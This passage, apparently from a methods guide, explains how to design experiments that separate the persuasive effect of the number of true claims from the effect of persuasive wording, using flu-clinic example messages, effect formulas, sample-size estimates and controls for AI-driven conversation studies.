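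But the effects of information and wording are closer in size than they may seem. If opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the information prompt's gain of 2.3 points over the basic prompt is a d of about 0.09, roughly the same as the smallest effect of polishing a complaint. The outcomes differ and the comparison is rough, but it would be wrong to call one effect powerful and the other negligible.

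### Crossing claims with wording

A tester can separate the two explanations with the four-version design used for two rhetorical devices, this time varying the number of claims and the wording.

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Few claims | The flu clinic on Mill Street is open on Saturday. The vaccine is free. | Who would turn down a free flu vaccine? The clinic on Mill Street is open on Saturday. |
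| Many claims | The flu clinic on Mill Street is open on Saturday from nine to one. The vaccine is free, the visit takes ten minutes and nobody needs an appointment. | Who would turn down a free flu vaccine? The clinic on Mill Street is open on Saturday from nine to one, the visit takes ten minutes and nobody needs an appointment. |

Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ stand for few and many claims, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ for plain and persuasive wording. As before, $Y(f, w)$ is readers' average response. The effect of information is the average gain from adding claims:

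$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y(f_1,w_0) - Y(f_0,w_0) + Y(f_1,w_1) - Y(f_0,w_1)\right]$$

The presentation effect is the average gain from persuasive wording:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y(f_0,w_1) - Y(f_0,w_0) + Y(f_1,w_1) - Y(f_1,w_0)\right]$$

The design also shows whether the two depend on each other:

$$\left[Y(f_1,w_1) - Y(f_1,w_0)\right] - \left[Y(f_0,w_1) - Y(f_0,w_0)\right]$$

If this last quantity is negative, persuasive wording helps more when there is little information, so it partly makes up for missing facts, while a positive value means that wording helps more when there are plenty of facts to support it.

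The tester should start with a list of true, relevant claims for each issue, and draw the short version's claims at random from those in the long version. Choosing the best claims for the short version would make extra claims look less useful than they are. Preferably, the tester should also not create the versions by telling a model to avoid facts, since that could make the model worse in other ways. Chen, Kalla and Le raise this objection to an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues.

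The main difficulty is length, because making more claims takes more words. One solution is to add a third version, with few claims but as many words as the version with many. The extra words could explain the existing claims more slowly, but shouldn't repeat them, because repetition can make a statement seem truer. Comparing the two versions with few claims would then show the effect of length, and comparing the two long versions would show the effect of the number of claims.

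Another version could contain many true claims that barely support the conclusion, such as the year the clinic opened. If it were as persuasive as the version with many strong claims, readers would be responding more to the number of claims than to their content.

At 0.30 points per claim, going from 4 claims to 12 should move opinions by about 2.4 points. To detect differences of 2 points, the four-version design needs about 5,000 readers, or 1,800 if readers also give their opinions beforehand and the two answers correlate at 0.8. Testing whether the effects of claims and wording depend on each other would again take about four times as many.

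Conversations need more control because the model chooses what to write in response to the other person. The tester could restrict the model to claims from a fixed list, then have a second model rewrite every reply in either plain or persuasive wording before the participant sees it. Someone would have to check a sample of the rewrites for added claims. Replies should also have similar lengths and the same delay. Otherwise, the experiment would again be unable to separate the effect of what the model wrote from the effects of length and speed.
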